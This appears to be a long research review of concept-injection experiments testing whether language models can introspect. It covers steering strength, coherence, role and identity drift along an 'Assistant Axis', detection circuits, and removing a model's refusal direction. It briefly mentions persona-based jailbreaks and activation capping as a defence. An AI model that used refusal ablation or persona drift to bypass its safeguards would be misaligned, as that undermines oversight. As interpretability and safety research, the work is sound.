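Some of the disagreement may come from how Izawa and colleagues generated the text. The model always chose its most probable next token on the benchmarks, but for the coherence scores it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, which occasionally produces an unlikely one. If steering makes a model less certain without changing its first choice, sampled answers will deteriorate before the benchmark answers do. A grader's score is still more relevant to Lindsey's experiment, because he also sampled the answers he used to calculate his success rates. Izawa and colleagues also found that their grader's judgments were consistent with people's.

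### Readable answers and intact reasoning

Coherence scores don't measure whether the model reasoned properly to its answer. Sprejer and colleagues tested this with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be humorous" into changes to a model's internal features. They applied 14 requests to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters while the models reasoned step by step through 171 MMLU questions.

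| | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Coherence without steering (out of 5) | Coherence with steering (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

When Sprejer and colleagues put the same requests in the prompt instead of steering, neither accuracy nor coherence fell, so the loss came from steering rather than from trying to be humorous while answering a law question. The loss varied widely between requests. On the smaller model, accuracy was 32% with steering for humour and 61% with steering for concise answers. The study used the tool's default strength throughout, so it can't show how accuracy changes with strength.

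Across individual answers, coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Answers with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, and those with a score of 5 were correct 70 to 90% of the time. Incoherent answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but a correlation of 0.3 means that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether answers were correct.

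Even this correlation may overstate the link with reasoning. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model did not mark its final choice in the required format, and this failure was strongly associated with incoherent text. In some of those cases, the model may have reasoned correctly to the right option but failed to mark it. On the other hand, answers were scored only as right or wrong, which limits how high the correlation could have been.

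Steering thus reduced MMLU accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in one study and hardly affected it in the other. The methods differ, but answer length may be part of the reason. The models in the first study had to write out their reasoning, so any disturbed text became part of the input for the final answer. Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the response. If their models answered with a single letter, steering would have had very little opportunity to affect it.

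The stable MMLU scores that Izawa and colleagues found give little reason to think the model was unimpaired in Lindsey's experiment. When asked "Do you detect an injected thought?", the model often commits itself in its first few words, much as it answers an MMLU question with a single letter. But Lindsey's injection is already active while the model reads the question, so even the first word comes from a disturbed state.

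A readable answer is weak evidence that the injection left the model undisturbed. Writing a grammatical sentence about dust takes far less information than answering a question about one's internal state, and a model can apparently still do the first when it can no longer do the second. "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" is easy to write once the prompt has supplied most of the words. A coherence filter will remove obviously damaged answers, but it can't show that a "yes" in the remaining answers came from an undisturbed comparison between the concept and its context.

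### Can the model still read a text under an injection?

Lindsey checks more directly whether an injection wipes out other information. He shows the model an ordinary sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and injects an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens. In one version of the prompt, he asks what word the model thinks about when it reads the sentence, and in the other he asks it to repeat the sentence. In both, he tells the model to answer immediately.

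He repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and concept, at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For the first prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 received the model's answer and a list of ten words, including the injected concept, and chose the word most closely related to the answer. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second prompt, the answer had to contain the sentence word for word.

Opus 4.1 could do both at intermediate strengths within a certain range of layers. It did best at the layer that worked best for detection, about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey counted only the combinations for which a model answered both prompts correctly, every Claude model he tested did well above chance at its best layer and strength.

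Concept vectors come from activations produced by a written word, so an injection might make the model treat "bread" as a word it had read, or overwrite the sentence that was there. This result is good evidence against that worry, because the sentence remained available at these settings. Lindsey also used the transcription task as a check in a separate experiment, in which he put a word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. He wanted to be sure that an injection on the earlier sentence had not replaced the text.

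The result may not be very robust, however. Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately. He presents the experiment as proof that the ability exists rather than as a measure of how general it is.

Transcription is also a fairly lenient test of whether the model's computation is intact. An injection two thirds of the way through the model doesn't affect the layers below it, so those layers have normal activations for every word of the sentence. Later tokens can use attention in those layers to copy the text. Lindsey suggests that the model may use early layers to transcribe the sentence and later ones to report the "thought". If so, a perfect transcription would be weak evidence that the later layers work well once the vector is present.

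The injection also stops at the end of the sentence, before the model answers, and Lindsey limits the answer to 5 tokens for the word and 15 for the transcription. In the main experiment, the vector is present throughout the question and the whole answer. A model could therefore pass the transcription test at a strength that would ruin its reply to the question about an injected thought.

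## How the model loses its role and identity at high strengths

At high strength, some of the fluent answers that fail no longer read like an AI system answering a researcher. When Lindsey injected "vegetables", the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". He describes this as a loss of the model's sense of identity, since a language model doesn't eat. The answer about a speck of dust is a milder case because the model makes no claim there about its own nature. Either sentence could come from an ordinary person, so these failures are harder to spot than garbled text, which a reader can recognize without knowing the question.

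A more extreme example came from the work that led to Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model normally says that it is an AI and has none. After the researchers amplified the feature, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a summary of the technical paper, the researchers had set the feature to ten times its highest value in the training data.

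That multiple is relative to the feature's own natural range, so it can't be compared with Lindsey's α. It is also far outside what occurs in normal use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the feature represents the bridge at very high activation, but argues that the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text in which the feature is active. A direction's effect at very high strength may therefore be a poor guide to what it represents at ordinary levels.

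### How far a model must move from its usual character

Pretraining teaches a network to continue any kind of text, and so to write in the voice of many characters. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them by default, a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to act as 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and asked every character the same 240 questions. From the average activations they computed

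Assistant Axis = default Assistant − average of the other characters

This is much the same subtraction that produces a concept vector, applied to a speaker instead of a word. The axis is close to the main direction along which the characters differ, and the default Assistant is within 3% of one end of that direction.

Lu and colleagues then steered the models away from the Assistant, at a middle layer and on every token. They told the models to take on 50 roles, such as economist or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, a model typically accepted the role but still identified itself as an AI. As a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen. With steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Steered further along the axis, it identified itself as "C-17", a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

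Qwen was the most likely of the three models to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between the two. Lu and colleagues scaled their vectors to the average activation length at the layer, so their strengths are relative to that length. But they found an order of changes rather than a common threshold. Low strengths made the models more likely to take on another identity, and higher strengths could make all three speak in mystical, theatrical prose. The balance between these effects depended on the model.

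The effect of steering also depends on which part of the model is steered. Izawa and colleagues steered the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward components toward personas such as "evil" at a fixed strength of 2.5. The persona became substantially stronger only when they steered the attention component of one particular layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

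A conversation can move a model along the Assistant Axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that help with coding or writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI drew them away. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes or describe its experience caused some of the largest drift. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis.

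Asking a model about an injected thought also asks it to reflect on its internal processes, so it may already have drifted somewhat from the Assistant role before a researcher injects anything. Lindsey's prompt might cause less drift than the messages in these conversations, because it sets a short task with a clear format, and bounded tasks tended to keep models in the Assistant role. Lu and colleagues didn't test Lindsey's prompt.

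### How a concept vector could displace the Assistant

Nobody has shown that concept injection changes a model's identity by moving it along the Assistant Axis, and a vector for a concept such as "bread" doesn't represent another speaker. But injection could still have this effect in at least two ways.

The concept vector may point away from the Assistant. Bards and poets were among the least Assistant-like characters, so a vector for "poetry" could easily have a component in that direction. The answer Lindsey reports about poetry as "a living breath" sounds rather like the mystical speakers. A vector for "algorithms" would probably have less of this problem. A researcher could easily check this by computing the dot product of each concept vector with the Assistant axis.

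Even a concept vector perpendicular to the axis would weaken the signal that later layers use to identify the speaker. Let a be the activation at some token when the model speaks as the Assistant, and b the activation when it speaks as someone else, both of the same length. Adding αv to each leaves the difference a − b unchanged, but if v is perpendicular to both, normalisation shrinks that difference by the same factor as the rest of the original state. At a relative dose of 2, the next component receives only 45% of it.

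### Why the speaker affects the measurement

Detection tests rely on the model's trained character to report what is happening inside the model, so that character's habits can affect the results. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests also teaches a model to deny having thoughts or internal states. They removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B and repeated the injections at strength 2. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the introspection rate from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose much less, from 0 to 7.3%. The injected vectors were the same, so most of the original model's missed detections can't have been due to injections too weak to have any effect.

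Macar and colleagues also changed the format of the conversation while keeping the layer and strength fixed. This altered the speaker's role without increasing the disturbance from the injection.

| Format | What the model has to do | Result in Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | Answer as the assistant | Baseline; no false positives |
| Plain text | Answer as the assistant, without the usual chat formatting | Lower detection; no false positives |
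| Reversed roles | Report injections as the "user" | Lower detection; no false positives |
| No roles | Continue text without any role labels | Lower detection; no false positives |
| Alice and Bob | Continue a narrative in which Alice, a researcher, tests Bob, an AI | Confabulation |
| Story | Write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state | Confabulation |

The model could therefore still tell injection trials from control trials when the roles were reversed, badly formatted or missing. This counts against the idea that only the Assistant character can report an injection, but it isn't decisive, because a chat model may still behave much like the Assistant in plain text. The Alice-Bob and story formats are a larger change, since the model writes lines for a fictional AI. A scene in which an AI examines itself and finds nothing would be dull, so it's not surprising that the model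 makes something up.

### Base models and training stages

Before post-training, a model has no settled Assistant role for an injection to displace. The base version of Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to strength. As Macar and colleagues raised α from 1 to 4, it claimed a detection on 39.5 to 41.7% of injection trials, close to its false positive rate of 42.3%. The prompt states that half the trials contain an injection, so a model that is simply writing a plausible continuation might claim a detection at roughly this rate.

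The open model OLMo-3.1-32B shows where this changes, because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining produces the base version, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Next, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The final stage uses reinforcement learning. The base and SFT versions had high false positive rates, and the SFT version did not correctly distinguish injection trials from control trials. The DPO version was the first to have a false positive rate of about zero and a moderate detection rate.

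To find out what was responsible, Macar and colleagues trained further versions themselves, using 5,000 preference pairs for those that started from the SFT model. These are some of their results at layer 25 and strength 4:

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
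| SFT version, then more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT version, then DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| SFT version, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Base version, then DPO | +8.4 | 2.4% |

The model had to learn from the contrast between good and bad answers, since imitating good ones wasn't enough. The subject of the preference data mattered much less. Training on any one domain produced some discrimination, which persisted when any one domain was left out. The model therefore doesn't seem to need training data about introspection in particular.

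The negative figures mean that those versions claimed a detection less often under injection than on control trials. Even so, the version with extra SFT had a higher introspection rate than the official DPO version, 4.6% against 3.5%, because it claimed injections so often that it sometimes named the right concept too. Comparing introspection rates alone would have wrongly ranked it above the DPO version.

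One plausible account is that DPO trains the model to reliably answer "no" on control trials, which makes an occasional "yes" informative. Lindsey's results with "helpful-only" models partly fit this account. These models share a base model with the production versions but have different post-training, intended to minimise refusals. Some of them often claimed injections on control trials. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had significantly higher true positive rates than false positive rates, so a model with a different character can sometimes still distinguish injection trials from control trials.

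### Has the model stopped noticing, or has the reporter gone?

A fall in detection at high strength could mean that the model no longer notices the injection, perhaps because too little of the context remains to make the concept stand out. Or the model could still register the injection internally but no longer respond as the character that would report it. For example, a model writing as the Golden Gate Bridge would be unlikely to describe thoughts of the bridge as unexpected.

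The detection rate can't separate these explanations. Suppose that a share s of the answers still comes from the Assistant, which reports injections at a rate d, and that the other speakers claim a detection at a rate c. Then

observed detection rate = sd + (1 − s)c

In Gemma 3 27B, the Assistant's detection rate, d, is about 39% at strength 4. Suppose a stronger injection replaced the Assistant with other speakers in half the answers. If those speakers never claimed a detection, the observed rate would halve to 19.5%, even though the Assistant was as good at noticing as before. If they claimed one as often as the base model does, the observed rate would be about 41%, so it would not drop, but about half of the claims would be worthless as evidence of detection. Control trials can't reveal c, the rate at which the other speakers claim a detection, because they have no injection to displace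 the Assistant. A zero false positive rate may therefore be weak evidence about a model that has lost its role.

Lindsey's coherence rule excludes some of these answers, but it groups a hallucinated speck of dust with garbled text. Lu and colleagues' grader has separate labels for the Assistant, human, nonhuman and mystical speakers, and nonsense. Applying those labels to the answers from an injection sweep would give an estimate of s. If detection also fell among the answers that still came from the Assistant, it would be more likely that the model had stopped noticing the injection.

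Internal measurements would also help. Macar and colleagues found features that promote the answer "no" and become less active under strong injection, just before the model answers. If these features were still less active at strengths where spoken detection had fallen, the model would still be responding to the injection, and the failure would have to lie elsewhere. That would fit the explanation that the model has lost the role in which it would report the injection, although a model can respond to a disturbance without noticing it. Internal detection and the spoken answer can differ. According to Macar and colleagues, *Latent Introspection* found signs of detection in intermediate layers when the sampled answers denied it.

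A more direct test would restore the Assistant persona and check whether detection returns. Lu and colleagues' activation capping could do this. It is a form of clamping that raises the activation's component along the Assistant Axis to a set minimum whenever it falls below that level. When the layers and minimum were well chosen, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

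A researcher could run the same strong injections with and without capping. If capping restored both the Assistant's voice and its detections, without raising false positives on capped control trials, the model had probably failed to report the injections because it had lost the Assistant role. If capping restored only the voice, the model had probably stopped detecting the injections. These interpretations are inferences, since none of the three studies (Lindsey; Macar and colleagues; Lu and colleagues) combined injection with capping.

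The minimum would also need to be raised. A strong injection makes the activation longer, so at the usual minimum the Assistant component would make up less of the activation than normal after normalisation. Capping might also strengthen the Assistant's tendency to deny having thoughts, which could keep reported detection low even if the model had detected the injection.

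## At which strengths models report an injection, and why

As injection strength rises, models at first report more injections and then fewer. Lindsey had the most success with Claude Opus 4.1 at strengths 2 and 4. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 27B. They tried four strengths between 1 and 8, and detection rose from 10.8% at strength 2 to a peak of about 39% at strength 4.

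The detection rates behind these averages differ widely between concepts. At strength 4, Gemma detected 63 of the 500 concepts in none of their 100 trials and 55 in at least 90. The average could therefore rise smoothly with strength even if each concept went quite abruptly from missed to detected.

One experiment supports this picture of a threshold. Macar and colleagues averaged the vectors of the concepts Gemma usually missed, did the same for those it detected in at least 32% of trials, and injected blends of the two:

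v(t) = average missed vector + t × (average detected vector − average missed vector)

Detection followed an S-shaped curve as t rose, and passed 50% at about t = 1.15. The blend changes direction as well as length, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

The models also differ in which concepts they detect. At strength 2, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". At strength 4, Gemma did best with concrete, distinctive things such as garlic and scorpions, and never detected irony or karma. Each comparison used a single strength, so some concepts that a model missed may be detectable at a different one.

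A simple way to think about the rise and fall is to split the measured rate in two:

measured detection = S(α) × C(α)

Here S is the share of injection trials in which the model registers the injection well enough to report it, and C is the share of those in which its answer is readable enough for the grader to accept. As a hypothetical example, if S were 40% and C were 100% at strength 4, the measured detection rate would be 40%. If S rose to 60% at strength 8 but C fell to a third, the measured rate would fall to 20%, even though the model registered the injection in more trials.

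### What random and reversed vectors show

S depends heavily on the direction of the injected vector, but also on its length. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, the model reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. With concept vectors a quarter of that length, it had both reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

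Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. The vector −v has the same length as v and lies along the same line, but it has no obvious meaning, because it represents how an average word differs from "bread". At strength 4, reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. With both random and reversed vectors, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. He suspects that the model made these words up, although it may still have detected that something was there.

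Reversed vectors work much better than random ones, even though neither has a clear meaning. A plausible reason is that later layers have learned to respond to the directions along which activations normally vary. A concept vector lies largely along these directions, and so does its reverse, while a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any one of them. In Gemma 3 27B, the typical cosine between a random vector and such a direction is 0.014. A component that responds to that direction would therefore receive only about a seventh as much input from the random vector as from a concept vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.1.

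*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues) contains a larger test of random vectors. The researchers showed a model ten numbered words, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and asked for the number of the affected word or "none". They took the permitted answer with the highest logit as the model's response, so they needed no grader. The strengths in the table are relative doses, chosen for each model to maximise accuracy with concept vectors.

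| Model | Relative dose | Correct position, concept vectors | Correct position, random vectors | Any position, random vectors | Any position, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Injecting a random vector made the models no more likely to report a position than injecting nothing did. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which would respond to any sufficiently large disturbance.

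The result for Qwen and Gemma is fairly convincing, since random vectors can't have caused more reports than the 3.4% and 4.6% that occurred in total. The Llama result is weaker because its rate without injection comes from only 30 prompts, nine of which produced a false report, so a modest effect could easily have been missed.

The comparison also favours the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues chose concepts that the models located well but did not select among the random vectors. Concepts from the low end of their final screening had accuracies of 1.7% in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma. In Qwen, accuracy for these concepts was hardly better than for random vectors.

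These results don't contradict Lindsey's 9 in 100. Zou and colleagues tested random vectors at the strength that worked best for concept vectors, and Lindsey's random vectors also had no effect at that strength.

### Is there a single direction that produces "yes"?

Direction might matter only because some concept vectors happen to contain a component that makes the model say "yes", so injecting them more strongly adds more of that component. Lindsey's results with reversed vectors count against this explanation, because reversing such a vector should push the model toward "no".

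Macar and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of concepts. For concepts A and B, they injected the difference A − B and, separately, B − A. Suppose that the model reports an injection only when the vector reaches some positive amount along one direction d. The two amounts are

(A − B) · d and (B − A) · d = −(A − B) · d

At most one of them is positive, so at most one of the two injections could trigger detection. But for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts, both injections did. The figure was only 3.2% for 1,000 pairs of usually missed concepts, so the model seems much more sensitive to disturbances along some lines than others, in both directions.

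Swapping out part of a detected concept's vector made Gemma miss it more often, and the swap also works in reverse. Concepts that Gemma usually missed had a detection rate of 8.8%. Giving them a detected concept's component along the direction that best separated the averages of detected and missed concepts raised this to 34.2%. Replacing everything except that component raised it to 32.8%. About as much of the relevant information therefore lies outside this direction as along it.

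These tests rule out the explanation that the model linearly reads a single direction, but any large disturbance could still push it toward answering "yes". Such a push could also work in both directions, and ruling it out requires control questions.

### How an injection removes the default "no"

To find out what happens between the injection and the answer, Macar and colleagues first replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value from trials without an injection, which should lower detection if the component helps the model detect injections. The largest drop, from 39.0% to 24.2%, came from replacing the output of the feed-forward part of layer 45, eight layers after the injection. When they instead copied a component's output from an injection trial into a trial without one, only this component raised detection significantly. No single attention head or attention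 layer mattered much.

They then analyzed the feed-forward layers with transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate a layer's computation as a large set of features. They selected the 200 features that pushed the model most strongly toward "no" just before it answered, and called them gates. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no".

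Many gates are most active without an injection and become less active as strength grows in either direction, so a plot of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V. Gemma's default answer is therefore "no", and an injection weakens the features that support that answer.

To test whether this causes detection, Macar and colleagues reset each gate in injection trials to its value in a control trial, which restored its support for "no". They call this "ablating" the gates, which is a little misleading because the gates are reset rather than removed. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' weakened values into control trials made Gemma claim an injection in up to 25.1% of them. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "yes" hardly changed detection. Gemma therefore seems to answer "yes" mainly because the gates' support for "no" weakens.

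A single feature can't produce the upside-down V by itself. Leaving normalisation aside, its input changes in a straight line with α, so a feature that a positive injection weakens should become stronger under a negative one. The gates must therefore receive input from other features that each respond to one side. A minimal version is

gate(α) = g₀ − a × max(0, α) − b × max(0, −α)

where g₀ is the activation without an injection, and a and b are positive. The second term grows only for positive injections and the third only for negative ones, so the gate weakens either way.

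Macar and colleagues call these upstream features evidence carriers. They become steadily more active as strength rises and are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some respond to one subject, such as a feature for geological terms that activates when the injected concept is granite. Others are more generic, including several for interjections. At strength 4, resetting all of the top-ranked gate's carriers to their control values roughly doubled that gate's activation.

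The evidence that the carriers cause detection is less specific than the evidence for the gates. Detection fell gradually from 38.6% to 13.8% as Macar and colleagues reset more carriers, but they had to reset 441,000 features to reach 13.8%. Resetting so many features must undo much of the injection's effect on the model, so the drop in detection is unsurprising. Copying all the carriers into control trials produced detections in only about 10.5% of those trials.

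The circuit also leaves much of the difference between concepts unexplained. Across concepts and strengths, the top gate's activation correlated with detection at only −0.228, which suggests that other factors matter too. "Monuments", which Gemma never detected, also suppressed the gate, though less than well-detected concepts did. Macar and colleagues suggest that some detections fail because the suppression is insufficient, which fits the threshold picture.

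### Attention heads that control whether a model reports

Zou and colleagues object to this work because a transcoder is an approximation, so its features may not match what the model itself computes, and because detection rates from a language model grader depend on how that grader reads free text. They therefore used their numbered-word task and looked for small groups of the model's own attention heads that control the answer.

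In each model, they searched the middle layers for 32 heads that would make it answer "none" when reset to their values without an injection. They separately searched for 32 that would make it report a position when given their values from an injection trial. The two groups overlap by about half. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the results were:

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
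|---|---|---|---|
| "None" on injection trials | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None" on injection trials, gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Position reported on control trials | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Position reported on control trials, gate heads copied from an injection trial | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

They call these "gate heads", but these heads are different from Macar and colleagues' gates, which are feed-forward features that support the answer "no" and become less active under injection.

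One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, have the most influence on which position the model names. Zou and colleagues gave a model gate-head outputs from an injection at one word and router-head outputs from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. Detecting an injection and locating it therefore involve partly separate components.

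Two differences in method could explain why Zou and colleagues found that attention heads matter, while Macar and colleagues found no single head that did. Macar and colleagues follow Lindsey in keeping the injection on until the end of the answer, so the vector is already present at the token where the model decides between "yes" and "no". Zou and colleagues inject at a single earlier word, so information about the injection can reach the answer only through attention. They also changed 32 heads at once, which can reveal an effect spread across too many heads to show up in any one of them.

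Their work tests more directly whether the length or the direction of a concept vector explains differences in accuracy between concepts. They rescaled every vector to the same relative dose, so these differences could not come from the size of the injection. They then compared well-located and poorly located concepts at two stages of attention. In the first stage, an attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, which determines where it attends. In the second, it combines information, called values, from the tokens it attends to.

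Well-located concepts differed from the others mostly in how well the change made by the injection lined up with what the attention heads read. The main change to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for these concepts, but the query picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly, so the attention score for the right position rose 1.76 to 5.31 times as much. The values showed a similar pattern.

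To test whether this affected the answer, Zou and colleagues removed from each gate head's output the five largest components of the change in values. Accuracy on the well-located concepts fell from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama, so the mechanism they describe is a less complete explanation for Llama. They tested only models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also used only one layer and one strength for each model, so the work doesn't show how these heads respond as strength changes.

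### Refusal ablation and the strength it requires

Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, at the cost of 7.3% false positives. Macar and colleagues had found the direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. At each layer, they then removed part of the activation's component along it:

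h′ = h − w × (h · r / ‖r‖²) × r

where r is the refusal direction and w sets how much to remove. They divided Gemma's 62 layers into 14 groups with separate values of w, and tried 500 combinations, looking for one that made the model comply with harmful requests and stay coherent.

The modified model's answers became incoherent at lower injection strengths than the original's, so Macar and colleagues compared the two models at strength 2 instead of the usual 4. This understates how well the original can do, since it detects about 39% of injections at strength 4. But the modified model detected far more than that at strength 2. Removing refusal seems to make detection both rise and fall at lower strengths.

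It is harder to say whether the change made Gemma more sensitive to injections or just more willing to say "yes". Suppose the model's internal evidence for an injection follows a bell curve across trials, an injection shifts the curve upward, and the model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds some threshold. The modified model's detection and false positive rates imply a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. With the same shift and a stricter threshold, a detection rate of 10.8% would correspond to a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, a model would usually give no false positives in a few hundred control trials. On these assumptions, a lower threshold could account for the whole improvement.

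That would fit the other evidence. The gates still showed the upside-down V after the ablation, which apparently left the detection circuit intact. The refusal direction is also almost perpendicular to the main direction along which concept vectors vary (cosine −0.09). That main direction is nearly the same as the one that separates detected concepts from missed ones.

A model with a lower threshold for reporting injections can still report them selectively. If half the trials contained injections, about 90% of the modified model's reports of one would be correct. Removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models at some layer and strength, while removing a random direction of matching size mostly did not.

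Macar and colleagues got a similar result by training the same five models to prefer answers that acknowledged a functional counterpart to human internal states over answers that denied one. Detection at strength 2 improved in every model, and false positives stayed near zero. Training the models to write more emotionally, by contrast, greatly increased false positives. The benefit therefore seems to come from countering the denial rather than from making the answers sound more introspective.

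### Does the model stop noticing at high strength?

In Gemma's circuit, evidence carriers become more active and gates become less active as strength grows. If this continues at the highest strengths, nothing in the circuit would restore the default "no", so S(α) should level off. The fall in measured detection would then have to come from C(α), that is, from broken answers.

Macar and colleagues' strength curves support the first part of this. The top gate's activation had a correlation of −0.851 with the size of the injection and was lowest at both extremes of the range. Two other highly ranked gates behaved the same way. But their detection curve can't confirm the second part, because their grader marks any incoherent answer as a "no". A response such as "violent crash violent violent violent" lowers the detection rate as much as a clear denial does.

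In the model with refusal removed, the gates still weakened as injection strength increased, but the answers became incoherent at lower strengths than the original model's did. So C can fall while the signal that suppresses "no" is still present.

An answer can also fail before it becomes incoherent. As α rises, the injected vector more strongly favours words related to the concept, and it does so directly. Weakening the gates makes "yes" more likely relative to "no", but to appear in the answer, "yes" must also score higher than a concept word such as "bread". Macar and colleagues' rules for the introspection rate count an answer that begins with the concept word as a failure. The yes-no margin could therefore keep rising while the introspection rate fell.

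The comparison of refusal ablation across five models uses the yes-no logits, with no grader. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest improvement came at strength 8, the top of the range. This suggests that a difference between injection and control trials can persist at that strength, although a general push toward "yes" could also produce this result.

A gate could weaken without the model detecting an injection, though. If a gate read only the original state and ignored the injected concept, its input would shrink as normalisation scaled that state down. A perpendicular injection and its reverse would shrink the input equally, which would also produce an upside-down V. The gate would then weaken because the model was losing information about the question, which is close to the opposite of detecting an injection.

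Dilution can't be the whole explanation at strength 4, because resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the gate's activation, so something was actively suppressing it. The upside-down V was also much weaker in the base model, where an injection should dilute the original state just as much. Dilution may account for a larger share of the drop at strength 8, which makes quiet gates weaker evidence of intact detection at the strength where that evidence is needed.

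The numbered-word task separates the two factors better. Zou and colleagues injected only at one word, not at the instructions or the answer. The models did best at relative doses of 3 to 6, which leave only 16 to 32% of the original state at the affected word after normalisation. Models can evidently still report accurately after a very large dose at one token. This supports the view that strong injections impair reports in Lindsey's test largely because they also cover the question and the answer.

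Still, in all three models the best dose was below 8, the highest that Zou and colleagues tried. The models chose among eleven fixed answers, so garbled text can't be the reason. Accuracy may have levelled off before 8, since the researchers chose the lower dose when two settings tied, or the models may have become somewhat worse at locating very strong injections.

The inference is therefore plausible but unproven. Macar and colleagues' copying method could test it directly. A researcher would record the gates' values at strengths 4 and 8 and copy each set into control trials, where the rest of the model is undisturbed and can still answer properly. If the values from strength 8 produced at least as many detections as those from strength 4, the signal that removes the "no" would have survived, and detections would have fallen because the model was less able to answer. Fewer detections would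 mean that part of the signal had been lost. To check for dilution, the researcher would also need to reset the evidence carriers at strength 8 and see whether the gates recovered as they did at strength 4.

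## Whether injection simply makes the model say yes

In Gemma, an injection leads to a "yes" mainly by weakening features that support "no". Macar and colleagues found this with a question about injected thoughts, but the same features might also support "no" when someone asks whether humans can breathe underwater. If so, a strong enough injection would make the model say "yes" to both questions, and its "yes" about injected thoughts would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

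A yes-bias of this kind would probably grow with injection strength, so it could produce the same rising curve as real detection. It would also raise the detection rate above the false positive rate, because the bias is absent without injection.

### Why control trials can't reveal the bias

Researchers who study perception have long needed to separate how well people tell a signal from noise and how readily they say "yes". Signal detection theory does this with two numbers. Let H be the hit rate, the share of signal trials that get a "yes", and F the false alarm rate, which is the same as the false positive rate. Then

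d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the evidence on signal trials and on noise trials. The response criterion, c, is positive for someone reluctant to say "yes" and negative for someone who says it readily.

Gemma with its refusal direction removed has a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion c of 0.55. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports d′ and c, for a test of whether models can tell word pairs they generated from pairs they were given. The criterion was negative in 8 of 12 combinations of model and test format, meaning that the model leaned toward claiming pairs as its own.

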